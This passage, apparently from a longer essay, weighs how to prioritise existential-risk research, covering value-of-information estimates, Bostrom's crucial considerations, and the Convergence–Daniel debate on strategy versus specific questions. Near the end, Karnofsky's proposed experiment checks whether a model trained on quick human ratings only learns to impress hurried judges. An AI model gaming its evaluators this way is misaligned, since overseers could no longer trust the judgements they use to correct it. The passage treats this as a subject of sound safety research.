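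He gave no numerical scores. For each project he wrote down how it was supposed to help, which organisations were already doing it, and the points for and against. He then picked four, in no order:

- talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI
- drafting legislation to reduce that risk
- persuading AI companies to train their models to give weight to animal welfare
- spending three to six months developing and assessing plans to improve animal welfare after transformative AI arrives

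Only the last is mainly research. Dickens distrusts his own liking for research and thinks that researchers usually overrate its value.

Dickens's case for advocacy rests largely on neglectedness. He cites LinkedIn data suggesting that three times as many people do research on AI governance as advocate for it. He also asked an AI tool to compare technical research with policy work, and it found about twice as many people and twice as much money in technical research. He thinks the true gap is larger, since the tool counted policy research as well as advocacy and left out many independent researchers. The summary by Rethink Priorities puts funding for implementation at under a tenth of all research funding. These figures are rough and measure different things, and none shows a large gap by the standards of the method. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a threefold difference is about one point and a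 tenfold difference is two, and either would still leave a close call. Dickens therefore needs his other arguments, chiefly that policy research already has diminishing returns and takes too long to have an effect if transformative AI is near.

The argument for work on animals is closer to the formula. Dickens supposes an 80% chance that AI aligned with human values will also be good for animals, leaving a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Since work on this gets much less than 20% of what AI safety gets, he concludes that an extra dollar does more good there. If the share is 5%, the upper limit in Rethink Priorities' summary, the advantage is fourfold. This assumes that a bad outcome for animals matters as much as a failure of AI safety, and that both are equally easy to prevent. Dickens has doubts about both assumptions, since he thinks the animal question is probably less important than existential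 risk and expects present training methods to fail on superintelligent AI, which would undo the training he recommends.

Dickens left several problems off his list even though he considers them more neglected than AI misalignment, because he saw almost no chance of solving them before transformative AI arrives. They include the welfare of digital minds and risks of astronomical suffering. He says some enormous issues have only one person in the world working on them. He also knew of nobody studying how to direct AI towards reducing other existential risks, but this did not reach his top four. Neither did aligning AI without the help of AI. He knew of no serious plan for doing so and thought a satisfactory one very unlikely to exist.

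Dickens compares well-directed policy work with supporting online forums such as LessWrong, which help almost every kind of AI safety work a little. If there are ten kinds, each worth one unit, and a forum makes each 20% better, supporting the forum is worth two units. Dickens puts the policy work at five. The forum would match that if it made each kind 50% better, or if it improved twenty-five kinds by 20%. As with a framework study, the value of broad work depends on how many projects it affects and how much it improves each.

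Dickens acknowledges that some of his judgements are tentative. He spent three months on the review, has no background in policy, and gave only an hour to some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. He describes a trade-off between weak recommendations that are easy to agree with and strong ones that make sense only to people who share certain beliefs, and says he leans towards the strong ones. He thinks it likely that one or two of the ideas outside his top four belong in it, but he doesn't know which.

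### Ranking options and paying to reconsider them

Dickens ranked projects by what he believed when he wrote. A decision analyst would also ask which of those beliefs a study might overturn. One might be his belief that advocacy does more good than harm. He thinks much past advocacy backfired because talk about AI's importance encouraged people to build it. Some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and he does not understand why. He reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support. He inferred that milder advocacy is probably safe too, but admitted he had no direct evidence. If he is wrong, two of his four projects could be harmful, so a study of this question could be valuable even to someone who agrees with his ranking.

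The invented foundation is choosing between programme A, which lowers the risk by 0.10 points on average, and programme B, which will probably achieve nothing. The 80,000 Hours framework scores uncertain outcomes by their average, so it would give B the same score as a programme certain to lower the risk by 0.09 points. If A and B cost the same, a funder who uses the framework picks A and has no further use for the framework.

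The value-of-information calculation uses the same figures and also favours A if no study is possible. But studying the option that the foundation ranked second would raise the expected result from 0.10 to 0.134 if the study is right 80% of the time. If the study is funded from the same budget and a programme's results fall in proportion to its funding, the foundation could spend up to a quarter of its budget on the study and still break even, since three-quarters of 0.134 is about 0.10.

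How much research to fund depends on its cost as well as on how much doubt it removes. Dickens considered research into why people fail to extrapolate from present AI to future dangers. He guessed that it would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and said he would rather spend $100 million on media projects than split it evenly between the research and media projects informed by the findings. Research that takes half the budget has to make the other half twice as effective to break even. In GCRI's example, the research took such a small share of the budget that a tiny improvement would have covered its cost.

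People who use the neglectedness framework recognise the value of learning. 80,000 Hours lists it as a reason to explore new problems, since a problem nobody has tried may turn out easier than it looks, and suggests counting what one learns as part of a problem's importance. But the three ratios give no way to calculate that value. The value-of-information formula gives the benefit of knowing whether B works, but not how much the foundation's own money adds. That depends on how much others are already doing. If another group is about to publish the answer, the foundation gains very little by paying for its own study.

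### An unanswered question as the problem

The foundation can close both gaps by treating the question "does B work?" as the problem to solve. Importance is then the value of perfect information, which is 0.06 points here. Tractability is the chance that a given percentage increase in research will answer the question, and neglectedness depends on how much research people have already done.

The remaining step is to estimate the chance of an answer. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem as solved once total spending reaches some threshold, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose researchers have spent z so far and have a chance p of an answer by the time the total reaches y. Suppose also that every doubling of the total up to y is equally likely to bring the answer. An extra dollar then has a chance of p ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)) of being the one that succeeds, where ln is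 the natural logarithm. The value of a little more research is

value per extra dollar = EVPI × [p ÷ ln(y ÷ z)] × [1 ÷ z]

This has the same form as a result in Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He set out to estimate the benefit of research and noticed that the answer split into importance, tractability and neglectedness, although he had not tried to reproduce the older framework.

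If researchers have spent $1 million on whether B works and have an even chance of settling it by the time they have spent $100 million, another $100,000 adds about a 1% chance of an answer, which is worth about 0.0006 points. If programme A costs $100 million, spending the $100,000 there would remove only 0.0001 points, so the research is about six times as good. If the answer had only an 80% chance of being right and the foundation had a 50% chance of acting on it, the research would be worth about 0.00018 points, still nearly twice as much as A. But if researchers had already spent $10 million and had an even chance of settling the question by the time they had spent $1 billion, another $100,000 would add only about a 0.1% chance of an answer. The research would then be worth less than spending the money on A, even if the answer were certain to be right and the foundation were certain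 to act on it.

The example treats the foundation's choice as a single decision. When many people will use an answer for years, someone will probably find it eventually, and extra research mostly helps people find it sooner. Cotton-Barratt therefore measures importance in such cases by the benefit of having the solution a year earlier. For a broad question about the long-term future, that benefit may be far less than the full value of the answer, unless an irreversible decision must be made before anyone else would find it.

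A question can also be neglected because its answer would change nobody's plans. Its value of perfect information is then zero, however neglected it is. Splitting a question can also leave its parts with no value on their own. Programme C in the previous section depended on two conditions, and studying only one of them was worth nothing. A narrow definition usually makes a problem look better than it is, but here it would hide the value of studying both conditions, so the funder should treat them as one question.

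Cotton-Barratt's model gives some support to people who favour large, difficult questions. He estimates that extra research into nuclear fusion returns $22 of benefit per dollar, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. If an even chance requires 10,000 times the present total, the return falls only to $11, because it depends on the logarithm of the difficulty. Importance and neglectedness can vary by factors of thousands, so researchers can still compare questions with only a rough idea of how hard each one is.

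This approach works only if an answer is possible and might come soon. Cotton-Barratt excludes perpetual motion machines, which are probably impossible, and journeys to other stars, which are certain to take a long time. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* likewise makes an exception for problems with no feasible plan of attack. A specific question about a treaty or a vaccine usually has such a plan. For a broad question about values or the far future, the main uncertainty is often whether researchers have any method that could answer it, even if the question scores high on importance and neglectedness.

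## The case for doing strategy research first

Value-of-information calculations and the neglectedness formula both start from options and dangers that someone has already listed. Nick Bostrom has argued since 2007 that people trying to improve the long-term future have probably left something important off their lists, and that finding it could reverse their plans. In 2019 Convergence Analysis used this worry to argue that extra money and researchers should go mainly to strategy research.

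### Crucial considerations

Bostrom introduced the term "crucial consideration" in *Technological revolutions* (2007), while discussing how to judge new technologies before anyone can foresee their effects. He developed the idea in a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), with the example of a hiker who has a map and a compass and is calculating how much water she can pour out to lighten her load and still reach her destination. She then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere, and her calculation is useless until she knows which way to walk.

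A fact or argument can also matter without changing any plan by itself. Bostrom calls it a "crucial consideration component" if it has a good chance of becoming part of a crucial consideration once someone finds the missing piece. The two conditions behind the hypothetical programme C were components of this kind, since each was worth knowing only together with the other.

### A deliberation ladder

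Sometimes one crucial consideration reverses a plan and the next reverses it back. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. One of his examples starts with the question of whether to vote in a national election and changes its answer nine times. Another concerns funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Parts of it come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The slides for the talk replace nanotechnology with an unnamed "X-Tech", and Bostrom sets out seven steps:

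1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. Don't fund it, because it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival.
3. Fund it, because someone will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and the risk is greater if irresponsible people do so.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for it.
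5. Fund it as heavily as possible, because hardly anyone will prepare until a huge project is under way. A project that starts early has more technical ground to cover, so it takes longer and leaves more time for preparation.
6. Oppose more funding, because superintelligent AI or universal surveillance could remove the danger from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not remove the dangers from them, and humanity will have to face those dangers anyway, so it is better to face them first.
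7. Don't oppose funding, because a small group has little influence on national budgets. Opposition would antagonise scientists who might otherwise help to make the technology safer.

Bostrom sees no reason to think that the seventh step is the last.

The fifth step is the least obvious. Suppose, for example, that a project started now would take 20 years and one started in ten years would take 15. The early project would deliver the technology in year 20 and the late one in year 25. If people prepare only while a project is running, the early start gives them 20 years and the late start 15. If they would start preparing now either way, the early start still gives them 20 years, but the late start gives them 25. The advice therefore depends on when people begin to prepare for a dangerous technology, which a historian could study by looking at earlier dangerous technologies.

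Much of the ladder depends on factual claims, such as who is ahead or how scientists treat people who oppose their funding. These questions came up through broad reasoning, but answering them takes more specific research. The last step also changes the kind of question, from whether the world would be better with less nanotechnology (step six) to what a small group can achieve (step seven), which is closer to tactics.

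An incomplete analysis can lead to a worse decision than no analysis. The EA Forum's entry *Crucial consideration* describes an altruist who becomes a vegan because of how factory farms treat animals. She then hears that demand for animal products increases the number of animals that get to live, and decides that eating them is permissible. Later she comes to believe that farm animals' lives contain more bad than good, so more animals means more suffering, and she returns to her vegan diet. By her final view, she would have done better to ignore both later considerations than to act on only the first of them.

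A simple model shows how much undiscovered considerations can matter. Suppose four remain, and each has an independent 30% chance of reversing the conclusion. Acting on a right conclusion gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses one. The present conclusion is then right only 51% of the time, and acting on it gains an average of 0.03. Finding one of the four considerations raises the average to 0.06, finding two to 0.16, three to 0.4, and all four to 1. Each discovery adds more than the one before, from less than 0.04 for the first to 0.6 for the last.

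Bostrom advises people who meet a striking new argument to change their estimates by less than it seems to call for, because more such arguments will probably follow. The model supports this advice. It also raises a problem for the argument that research is worth doing because many crucial considerations remain. The more there are, the less the next one is worth by itself, so the argument depends on a research programme being able to find most of them.

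Bostrom expects ladders mainly when people try to maximise welfare across the whole future, as a consistent utilitarian would. He suggests four reasons:

- Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have learned from the results, but nobody has had such feedback about civilisations billions of years from now.
- The goal itself is hard to understand, for instance if the universe might be infinite.
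- Humanity may be close enough to a turning point to influence it but still too far away to see how.
- Researchers have only recently found some of the ideas they need for this kind of search, so they are still making basic discoveries with them.

If the last reason is the main one, discoveries should become rarer as researchers run out of new ideas, and some critics think they nearly have.

### When even the sign is unknown

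Bostrom wants a few broad quantities that people can try to increase or reduce to lower existential risk, without tracing every consequence of what they do. He calls these signposts. Chess programs use a similar shortcut. A program cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and then scores the position by rough signs of advantage, such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king.

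A signpost is useful only if people can tell whether an action moves the world towards it and have strong reason to think that moving towards it is good. "Maximise expected value" fails the first requirement because it gives almost no help with a specific decision. The number of people in Bostrom's lecture room is easy to count, but it fails the second requirement because nobody knows whether having more people there would be better.

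His 2014 list, which he called very tentative, favours faster progress in controlling AI, cooperation between countries and biological enhancement of human thinking, but slower progress in computer hardware. Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might allow people with less understanding to build it. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad. He was also unsure about preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, since a limited disaster might lead people to build better safeguards. In one deliberately awkward example, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time, but its main effect on the world might be to bring AI slightly closer and so make things worse.

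In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Rozendal and colleagues quote, Bostrom argues that strategic analysis is especially necessary when people are unsure about the central questions as well as the details. He adds that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning whether more of them would be good or bad.

The value-of-information formula partly supports him. Suppose a programme has a probability p of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm, and a funder can either run it or leave it alone. Perfect information about which it will do is worth p or 1 − p units, whichever is smaller. This is 0.5 when the funder thinks good and harm are equally likely, and only 0.1 when she is 90% sure of either. If she knew the programme would do good but not whether it would do 0.5 units or 1.5, the information would be worth nothing, because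 she would run it either way. Doubt about whether a programme does good or harm therefore makes an answer more valuable than the same amount of doubt about the size of its effect, but it doesn't make the answer easier to find.

Bostrom's talk lists more analysis as only one of several partial remedies. He also advises against hasty and irreversible acts, and suggests building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely and giving weight to several moral theories at once, as if each had delegates in a parliament. He suggests that someone whose reasoning about the far future keeps reversing might give more weight to near-term goals until it settles, which would move effort away from strategy research.

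### Convergence's four premises

Rozendal and colleagues take Bostrom's remark about AI and apply it to existential risk as a whole. Their argument has four premises:

1. People in the field agree on the goal of reducing existential risk, and further thought about values is unlikely to change it much.
2. The means are unclear. Strategic uncertainty is not knowing which actions help, which do nothing and which do harm, and the field has a great deal of it.
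3. Researchers can get the missing information at a reasonable cost.
4. Acting without that information can do lasting harm.

They conclude that strategy research should have higher priority than other existential-risk research. This conclusion depends on their premises being true of the field at its current stage, and they say that fields at a different stage need different priorities.

Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* casts doubt on the first premise by arguing that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future would contain more good than bad. On a strong version of this view, he finds reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Kruus questions the goal itself, so the usual reply to moral disagreement, that people with different values can share a goal, doesn't help.

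Bostrom's account also fits badly with the premise. He says some crucial considerations arise because the goal is hard to understand. His slides list areas where more may remain to be found, including infinite worlds, whether to maximise total or average welfare, and the moral importance of insects. These are questions for framework research. Anyone who cites Bostrom as evidence that large discoveries remain must therefore accept that many may lie above the strategy level, and that some could change the goal that Convergence takes as fixed.

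The second premise is easier to accept. Convergence describes strategic clarity as knowing the relevant actors, the available actions, how the future might develop from them, which sequences of actions are good, how to rank those sequences, and that no important consideration is missing. In 2019 it thought the field had only a basic understanding of each. But nobody could confirm the last of these, so a field that required full clarity before moving on would never do so.

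To support the third premise, they point to two discoveries that redirected the field: that AI might be an existential risk, and that synthetic biology might be too. They also list open questions whose answers would change priorities, such as how widely the risk is spread across causes, when AI capability might start to rise rapidly, and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. This shows that answers would be useful and that people have found a few before, but not that the remaining questions can be answered at a similar cost. They say that success is hard to predict. They also accept that there may already be enough strategic knowledge, but too few people willing and able to act on it. In that case, they would spend the money on persuading influential people or on giving more influence to people likely to decide well.

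The fourth premise requires the harm to be lasting. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of gaining one unit and a 40% chance of losing one, so acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If a study could reveal the outcome in advance, but the delay halved the possible gain, studying first would be worth 0.3. But if the funder could act, see the result and undo a mistake for a total loss of 0.1, acting at once would be worth 0.56. When people can reverse their mistakes with little loss, trying something is often the better form of research.

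### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues think it is too simple to say that people should settle values, then strategy, then tactics, and only then act, as the four premises might suggest, because people specialise and a field works at several levels at once. They therefore propose a model of where the next unit of effort should go. In this model, the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which is the pattern Feng expects of most returns.

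Two obstacles hold back the early phase of strategy research. The first is uncertainty about values. Researchers who don't know what they value will often choose strategic questions that turn out to be irrelevant, but more work on values can remove this obstacle. The second is that the strategic questions themselves are vague and hard to separate. Settling a moral dispute won't help with this, so strategists have to define the concepts and work out which questions are central, and progress is slow while they do.

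In the middle phase, these obstacles weaken. Answers to broader questions rule out many irrelevant specific ones, so more projects succeed, and each success raises several new questions worth studying. The paper predicts exponential growth in this phase.

Growth slows in the late phase because researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on information nobody has yet, or belong to a lower level. By then the level below has passed its own early phase, and an extra project there does more good than one at the higher level.

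The model is about where extra effort should go, so it doesn't imply that everyone should work on strategy. Moral philosophers may do the most good by staying in their field, because their skills are specialised and later findings may raise new questions about values. The paper also supports doing some tactics research now. This research may produce findings that take little effort and help many different plans, it can resolve some strategic doubts, and it trains people who can respond quickly when a strategy emerges. In response to the complaint that effective altruists discuss too much and do too little, the paper uses the model to argue that a field at this stage should mostly do research, and will act more as it learns more.

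The pattern is plausible, but the curves are not based on data. The paper doesn't measure the value of past research at any level or explain how to tell which phase a field is in. This matters because the early and late phases look alike to researchers in the field. On a logistic curve, the most familiar kind of S-curve, the rate of progress is proportional to the share of the value already gained multiplied by the share still to come, so it is the same when researchers have gained 10% of the value as when they have gained 90%. If strategy research produces few results, the field may still be clarifying its questions, or it may have already answered the ones it could. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether results are becoming more or less frequent.

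The authors' model is also in tension with their argument that strategy research is valuable now because the field is immature, since progress in the model's early phase is slow. If progress follows a logistic curve and one unit of work would take a field from 50% of the total value to 73%, a field at 10% would reach 23% after one unit, 45% after two and 69% after three. The second and third units each add more than the first. Early work is valuable partly because it makes later work more productive, so someone who pays for it needs reason to think that others will pay for the later stages, or that the field has already reached the steep part of the curve.

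### The rule for choosing a level

Rozendal and colleagues sum up the model in the rule "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They believe that in existential risk this level is strategy. The rule calls for maximising both the height of the level and its sensitivity, but the highest level may not be the most sensitive.

The two readings of the rule conflict when applied to the invented foundation's three studies. If sensitivity means how much a study improves the expected result, the strategy study scores 0.034 when it is right 80% of the time, the tactics study 0.01 and the framework study 0.0037. Strategy is then the most sensitive level, but framework is the highest sensitive level, because it is above strategy and is also sensitive to new information. If the strategy study is right only 60% of the time, its score falls to 0.008. Tactics is then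 the most sensitive level and framework is still the highest sensitive level, so strategy research doesn't come first under either reading.

A workable version of the rule would rank questions by sensitivity first and use their level to settle close cases. It makes sense to prefer the higher-level question in a close case because its answer may make some of the lower-level work unnecessary. But a planner can count that saving as part of the higher-level study's value. If she also counts every decision the answer bears on, the question's level gives her no further reason to choose it. The rule then amounts to picking the study with the highest value of information for its cost, whatever its level.

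### Harm from acting too early

People who talk to policymakers learn things they couldn't learn from outside, such as how receptive officials are to existential risk. Rozendal and colleagues accept this but think the risks make these conversations less valuable. Someone who approaches the wrong officials, or approaches the right ones badly, might make governments less likely to take the subject seriously. Rozendal and colleagues warn that uninformed action could backfire in ways that are hard to predict and hard to reverse.

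They describe this danger in general terms and give no example of it happening, but a comment on *The invisible side of AI governance* offers some support. The post draws on work at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and the commenter works in the same French circles. The commenter says the post underestimates the side effects of inexperienced people playing politics. The commenter also doubts that CeSIA's efforts caused the successes it partly claims credit for, because it is so hard to establish what caused a political result. If nobody can tell whether a meeting helped bring about a good policy, it will also be hard to show that a clumsy meeting prevented one.

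Max Daniel, commenting on the original essay, objected that many ways of dealing with government are both safe and informative. Researchers can study past cases, interview officials or work in a ministry to understand how it operates, without recommending anything. Rozendal agreed and replied that they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting". He added that being part of a system or observing it from inside can be very valuable and doesn't seem very risky if one doesn't attempt big changes.

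This concession considerably narrows the fourth premise. The premise still gives a reason to delay a campaign or a new law, but not to prefer a general study of strategy to a year spent learning how one ministry makes decisions. Under Convergence's broad definition, that year could count as strategy research if its purpose was to inform a strategy. Someone who favours specific questions could accept the warning about premature action and continue the same work.

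Even action that changes things can be worth its risks if the stakes are limited. In a footnote, the paper suggests that work on AI policy should concentrate on the near and medium term, where it will still teach people something and is much less likely to do long-term harm. The paper also recognises that other people may make early action necessary. If a government is about to adopt a premature national AI policy that will be hard to reverse, and nobody can persuade it to wait, intervening to limit the damage may be better than continuing to study. Believing that human-level AI will arrive soon would also favour acting on the current best guess.

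### Harm from strategy research

Rozendal and colleagues believe that strategy research is less likely than action to cause harm directly. Its recommendations are general, so they are less likely to be wrong. More steps separate the research from any action, which gives more chances to catch a mistake. Strategists can also change course as they learn, and part of their job is to ask whether to continue strategy research at all.

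The extra steps protect against mistakes only if someone checks the work along the way. People may treat a general conclusion as settled and build on it without checking. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects to treating risks as almost independent of one another, which it finds both in the field's published work and in the assumptions behind its programmes. If the objection is right, a mistaken general assumption has spread into much of the field's more specific work.

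A mistake in a general recommendation can also affect more programmes. Suppose one programme follows a specific recommendation that has a 20% chance of being wrong, while ten programmes follow a general recommendation that has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of misdirected programmes is 0.2 for the specific recommendation and 0.5 for the general one. If the general recommendation is wrong, all ten programmes go wrong together, leaving none unaffected for comparison. High-level conclusions can also be definite, such as whether to fund a technology or oppose it, and a mistake about whether the technology does more good than harm would reverse that choice.

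The paper discusses three ways strategy research could do harm, the first of which is through information hazards, or risks that come from true information. Someone mapping existential risks may discover a new way to cause a catastrophe, and publishing it could give ideas to malicious or careless people. Publishing a plan may also help people who want to stop it, so the paper advises against drawing public attention to conflicts of interest unless the other side already knows about them. It still recommends that researchers share far more of their unpublished thinking, except where it is hazardous. Judging which ideas are hazardous takes some of the strategic understanding that the field is said to lack. Keeping ideas private also means that fewer people can correct them or act on them.

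Strategy research can also waste money and talent. The authors think it very likely that a number of projects do, and say that a project's value is hard to estimate even after it ends, because its effects are hard to trace. They suggest evaluating research organisations to reduce the waste. For donors they recommend "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. This works well if a failed project wastes only its grant. If some failures also spread dangerous information or mislead people, that damage could outweigh the successes, and backing a wide range of unusual projects could do harm on average.

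The remaining danger is that strategy research could cause confusion. Poor research makes good research harder to find, and strategists might exaggerate how uncertain everything is. Careful people would then hold back while less careful ones took the lead. The same problem arises at the third step of the nanotechnology ladder, because a warning restrains only those who listen to it. Suppose five companies are developing a dangerous technology, and the two with the best safety work would pause for a year after reading that its effects are unclear. Even accurate research could then let companies with weaker safety work take the lead. Before publishing such a warning, a strategist would need to know which companies are likely to heed it, how far ahead they are, and whether a government could make the others wait too.

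## The case for specific, grounded questions

A strategist who wants to know which companies would heed a warning needs to know those companies well, because general reasoning about competition isn't enough. Max Daniel's reply to Rozendal and colleagues is largely about such problems. He agreed that people trying to reduce existential risk face a lot of strategic uncertainty, but doubted that more strategy research would reduce that uncertainty much.

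### What strategists can still find

Daniel thinks there is very little room for useful strategy research that uses neither data nor tactical knowledge, and that effective altruists have already done most of it for existential risk. He accepts that such work has produced insights, like the finding that people create far more existential risk than nature does. But he thinks the remaining questions are either intractable or require intimate knowledge of a particular setting, which a researcher might get from tactics research or from access to an organisation's internal information.

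His example is how to divide resources among existential risks. He is pessimistic about outside researchers who consider this in the abstract, but tends to be excited about work that immediately helps Open Philanthropy decide where its money should go. The subject is almost the same, but someone working with a funder knows who will use the answer and which options they are considering, so the research is more likely to be used.

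Daniel also believes that many more crucial considerations exist, but doubts that anyone can reliably find them this way. If he is right about both, the search is worth little. In the earlier model with four undiscovered considerations, finding only one added very little.

His main evidence was that he could point to few specific, valuable results from the previous five years of strategy research, despite the resources that FHI and others had put into it. He called his overall view weakly held and said he was mostly stating it rather than arguing for it. He knew that people whose judgement he respected disagreed.

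### Cheap factual projects

Daniel would put more effort into informing research, where he sees many "easy wins". His examples include:

- more complete data on what goes into AI research and what comes out of it, since he found large gaps in the figures from both AI Impacts, a small research group, and the better-funded AI Index
- a list of AI capability milestones that forecasters could use
- interviews with US government officials to find out how they understand AI
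- an accessible summary of theories about why the Industrial Revolution began when and where it did
- a similar summary of which properties of AI matter most for its effect on economic growth
- many specific facts about China

He thought he could come up with ten to a hundred such projects. For each, he would pay a significant amount for an answer he could trust without doing the research himself, though he wondered whether this was too low a bar.

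Some of these projects are broad. The causes of the Industrial Revolution are a large subject, but a competent historian could finish a summary of the main theories and other historians could check it. The interviews could save advocates from mistakes. Before asking officials to do anything about extinction risk, an advocate would learn whether they had heard of it and what they thought "AI" meant.

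The argument depends heavily on cost. The hypothetical foundation's strategy study was worth 0.034 points at 80% accuracy and 0.008 at 60%. Suppose the foundation could buy twenty factual projects for the same price, each with a one-in-five chance of improving programme A by 0.01 points. If the improvements add up, the twenty projects are worth 0.04 points, slightly more than the study at 80% accuracy and five times as much as the study at 60%. If each project had only a one-in-ten chance, the twenty would be worth 0.02 points, and the choice would depend on how accurate the foundation expected the strategy study to be.

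Daniel says easy wins often require expertise in an existing field or the initiative to start something new, and he wants effective altruists to value both more highly. Some people with policy experience say much the same about advice to governments. One consultant who has also worked in government says asking a government to improve disease surveillance is about as useful as asking it to boost the economy by raising productivity. Officials can do much more with a request to set up one particular surveillance system.

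### Findings that move up the levels

Daniel, a reader of the original essay, objected to its top-to-bottom sequence of levels. He thinks moving in both directions is very important, because tactical work can raise new strategic questions and settle some old ones.

One policy researcher recommends that newcomers write down what a specific agency or funder should do, in as much detail as possible, including how it could go wrong. They then decide what evidence would convince them that the proposal is wrong, and look for it in the literature and in conversations with experts. They may end up improving the proposal or abandoning it. They may also discover that many proposals in the area depend on the same unanswered factual question, which is a strategic finding even though they set out to do tactical work.

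Rozendal accepted this, and his co-author David Kristoffersson went further, agreeing that strategy research without any tactics or data cannot be useful. But Kristoffersson thought a smaller amount of both would support highly valuable work, and that the field was "just scratching the surface". He added that deciding which facts to gather is itself a strategic question. Rozendal pointed to questions that academics have little incentive to write papers about, such as which actions and institutions are needed to reduce existential risk.

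Kristoffersson conceded that outside researchers could easily waste their time on the whole question of how to divide resources among risks, but he was fairly optimistic about their work on its parts. Rozendal was about to spend a summer as an intern at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, working on almost exactly the question Daniel had dismissed.

After these concessions, the two sides differ mainly over how much data a strategist needs before general reasoning becomes productive. Examples would have helped, and Daniel asked for past strategy research that the authors considered valuable and for how they planned to do more. Kristoffersson said he was considering a post on promising projects and a research agenda. Convergence Analysis later published its list of crucial questions, which it describes as partly a research agenda. The list includes topics strategists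 might study but can't establish how much data they need to answer the questions.

### Executives, profit and prediction

Daniel expects most further progress on strategic uncertainty to look like executives debating their company's strategy rather than Newton working out his theory of mechanics, so he is reluctant to call it research. The executives already know their products, staff and rivals, and need to combine what they know into a decision.

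Rozendal replied that the best company strategies also draw on extensive research by employees and consultants, and that meetings raise questions for further research. Kristoffersson observed that the idea of reducing existential risk itself came from what he would call research. He wanted more work of that type, though he thought it would have to differ in some important way to produce new knowledge.

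Rozendal also pointed out that companies get clear feedback from their profits, which usually fall when a strategy is bad, while organisations working on existential risk have no equivalent. A foundation with a bad strategy for preventing extinction will probably see nothing unusual, because humanity is likely to survive the next few years whatever the foundation does. Executives in this field therefore need careful analysis more than business executives do, but have fewer ways to tell whether it is any good.

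*Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* attributes much of the difficulty of strategic thinking to a lack of feedback. People reasoning about long-term factors have to extrapolate from past trends and draw analogies with things they understand better, and it can be hard to tell whether their conclusions make sense. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of AI models, get much more feedback from their experiments.

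Rozendal and colleagues admitted that it is hard to predict which strategy projects will succeed. A commenter on LessWrong asked why strategy research should be valuable at all, when people can predict so little in most of the areas where existential risk arises. Convergence replied that strategy research is how people get better at predicting, and that it was not recommending just any research that looks strategic.

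The invented foundation's choice partly supports the objection, because a strategy study had no value there if it was right less than about 54% of the time. But some strategic findings, such as the bound on natural extinction risk derived from the fossil record, need very little forecasting. Tactical advice also relies on prediction. For example, a plan to build trust between two governments depends on assumptions about how each will respond.

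Convergence's reply is convincing only if strategists make predictions that someone can check. Daniel's list of capability milestones would help by giving forecasters definite events to predict. The commenter also said that decision-makers need an at least somewhat predictive model of the system they are trying to change. Strategists and people who favour specific questions could build such a model together.

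### Questions tied to a decision

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, shares Daniel's doubts about finding new crucial considerations but still favours big questions. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), he lists questions about transformative AI whose answers would let funders and others do much more. He makes each question specific by saying what people would do differently if they knew the answer.

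| Question | What an answer could change |
| :--- | :--- |
| How hard will AI alignment be? | Whether to promote caution and cooperation or to help careful developers move faster |
| Which experimental results would change estimates of that difficulty? | Which experiments to fund, or which results to ask forecasters to predict |
| Which alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Whether to launch the prize, and for what |
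| Would it be better for a particular country or company to develop transformative AI first? | Whether to spend heavily on making that outcome more likely |
| How should funders with a long-term outlook invest? | How they manage tens of billions of dollars |

Alignment here means getting AI systems to act as people intend. If there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, Karnofsky thinks funders could spend a huge amount on spreading those arguments and pushing for cooperation. If there were good arguments that it won't be, they could put money and talent into speeding up AI development by people likely to use it wisely. These policies conflict, because helping one developer move faster can intensify a race. Even a rough answer about how hard alignment will be could therefore be very useful.

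The value of the investment question is easier to calculate. Over ten years, $10 billion grows to about $16.3 billion at 5% a year and to about $17.9 billion at 6%, so advice that added one percentage point to the annual return would be worth about $1.6 billion. Karnofsky estimates the value at more than $1 billion.

He also suggests ways to start on questions that look too vague to study. To study how hard alignment is, a researcher could imagine that companies will develop transformative AI within months using present techniques, and write down exactly what they should do to make it safe. She would then estimate the chance of catastrophe if they followed her plan, publish the plan and the estimate, and ask critics where they disagreed. Disputing a specific step in the plan is easier than arguing about whether alignment is "hard".

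The question about experiments bothers Karnofsky himself, since he could not easily describe even a hypothetical result that would make him confident an AI system was safe. He proposes starting with a deliberately naive experiment. Researchers train a language model to give answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless after a quick look, then ask other people to examine the answers much more closely. If the answers still look good, this is some evidence that the training did more than teach the model to impress hurried judges. The researchers then list everything wrong with this experiment, design a better one, and repeat until the results would change the minds of both optimists and pessimists.

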